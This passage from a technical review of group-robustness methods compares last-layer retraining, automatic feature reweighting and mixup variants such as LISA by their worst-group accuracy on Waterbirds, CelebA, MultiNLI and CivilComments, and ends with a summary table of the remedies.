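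They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM training and for last-layer retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining significantly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out groups were more balanced than the training groups, and reduced it when they were less balanced. For a given ratio, retraining the last layer gave about the same accuracy as training a whole network with ERM. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, so equal groups were not always best.

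This also explains the 2023 result. The starting models were trained with class upsampling, which lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, so retraining had more lost accuracy to recover. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, whose groups are more balanced.

A similar explanation applies to automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, developed for data without group labels. It retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the ERM model predicts poorly. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class, the weight of example $i$ is proportional to

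$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ balances the classes and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ has about 35 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p=0.99$. Many poorly predicted examples belong to minority groups, so the weights partly balance the groups.

Retraining the last layer can also repair a model whose worst-group accuracy has already collapsed. On CelebA, Hill and colleagues took a model trained with class upweighting and retrained its last layer on class-balanced held-out data. This brought worst-group accuracy back to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM model. Much of the damage from long training therefore seems to be in the last layer, while the features remain usable. The test used fixed class weights, so it is only indirect evidence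 for group DRO.

The balancing method matters in the last layer too. On CelebA, retraining on a group-balanced subsample consistently beat upsampling or upweighting the held-out groups.

### Mixing and editing examples

Mixup adds variety to the training data instead of discarding any. It trains on blends of two examples,

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,$$

with a new random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each time. Besides weakening the link between background and label, this keeps changing the details of each image, which should make memorisation harder.

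Nguyen and colleagues list published results for three related methods. LISA blends examples chosen by their labels and attributes. It reached worst-group accuracies of 89.2% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 72.6% on CivilComments, which are 1 to 3 points above the group DRO figures in the same comparison. UMIX, which needs no group labels for training, reached 90.0%, 85.3% and 70.1% on the same datasets. CAMEL generates versions of images with a different attribute, and reached 89.1% on Waterbirds. The figures come from different papers, so small differences between methods mean little.

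Early stopping still improved mixup in Han and Zou's comparison, so mixup does not remove the need for it. But without early stopping in either method, mixup finished 3 to 14 points ahead of group DRO. Delzer and Bender got good results from adding edited images, but their results do not show whether accuracy later declines.

### The remedies compared

The next table gives worst-group test accuracies in percent for Waterbirds (W), CelebA (A), MultiNLI (M) and CivilComments (C). The CivilComments figures are not directly comparable because LaBonte and colleagues used four groups and Nguyen and colleagues used 16.

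| Remedy | Group labels needed | Data used | Worst-group accuracy | Evidence from long training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subsampling by group | Training and validation sets | 3–19% of the training set | W 89.1, A 85.6, M 68.9, C 71.8 | Average fell by 1.5 points without early stopping or strong weight decay; no collapse in Hill and colleagues' curves |
| Mixture balancing | None for training; worst-class accuracy can guide the choice of ratio | Part of the larger class discarded | W 81.1, C 77.6; below 74.1 on A | Trained without early stopping; less collapse on A |
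| Deep feature reweighting | Held-out set | Training set for the features, balanced held-out set for the last layer | Similar to or better than the best earlier methods | In a related test with class balancing, retraining repaired a collapsed model on A |
| Group DRO on the last layer | 30% of the training set, plus the validation set | Full training set, in two parts | W 89.6, A 90.6, M 77.9, C 68.6 | On W, 89.7 with features from epoch 50 and 87.7 from epoch 250 |
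| Mixing examples (LISA) | Training and validation sets | Full training set | W 89.2, A 89.3, C 72.6 | None for LISA; ordinary mixup lost 2.5 to 6.2 points without early stopping |
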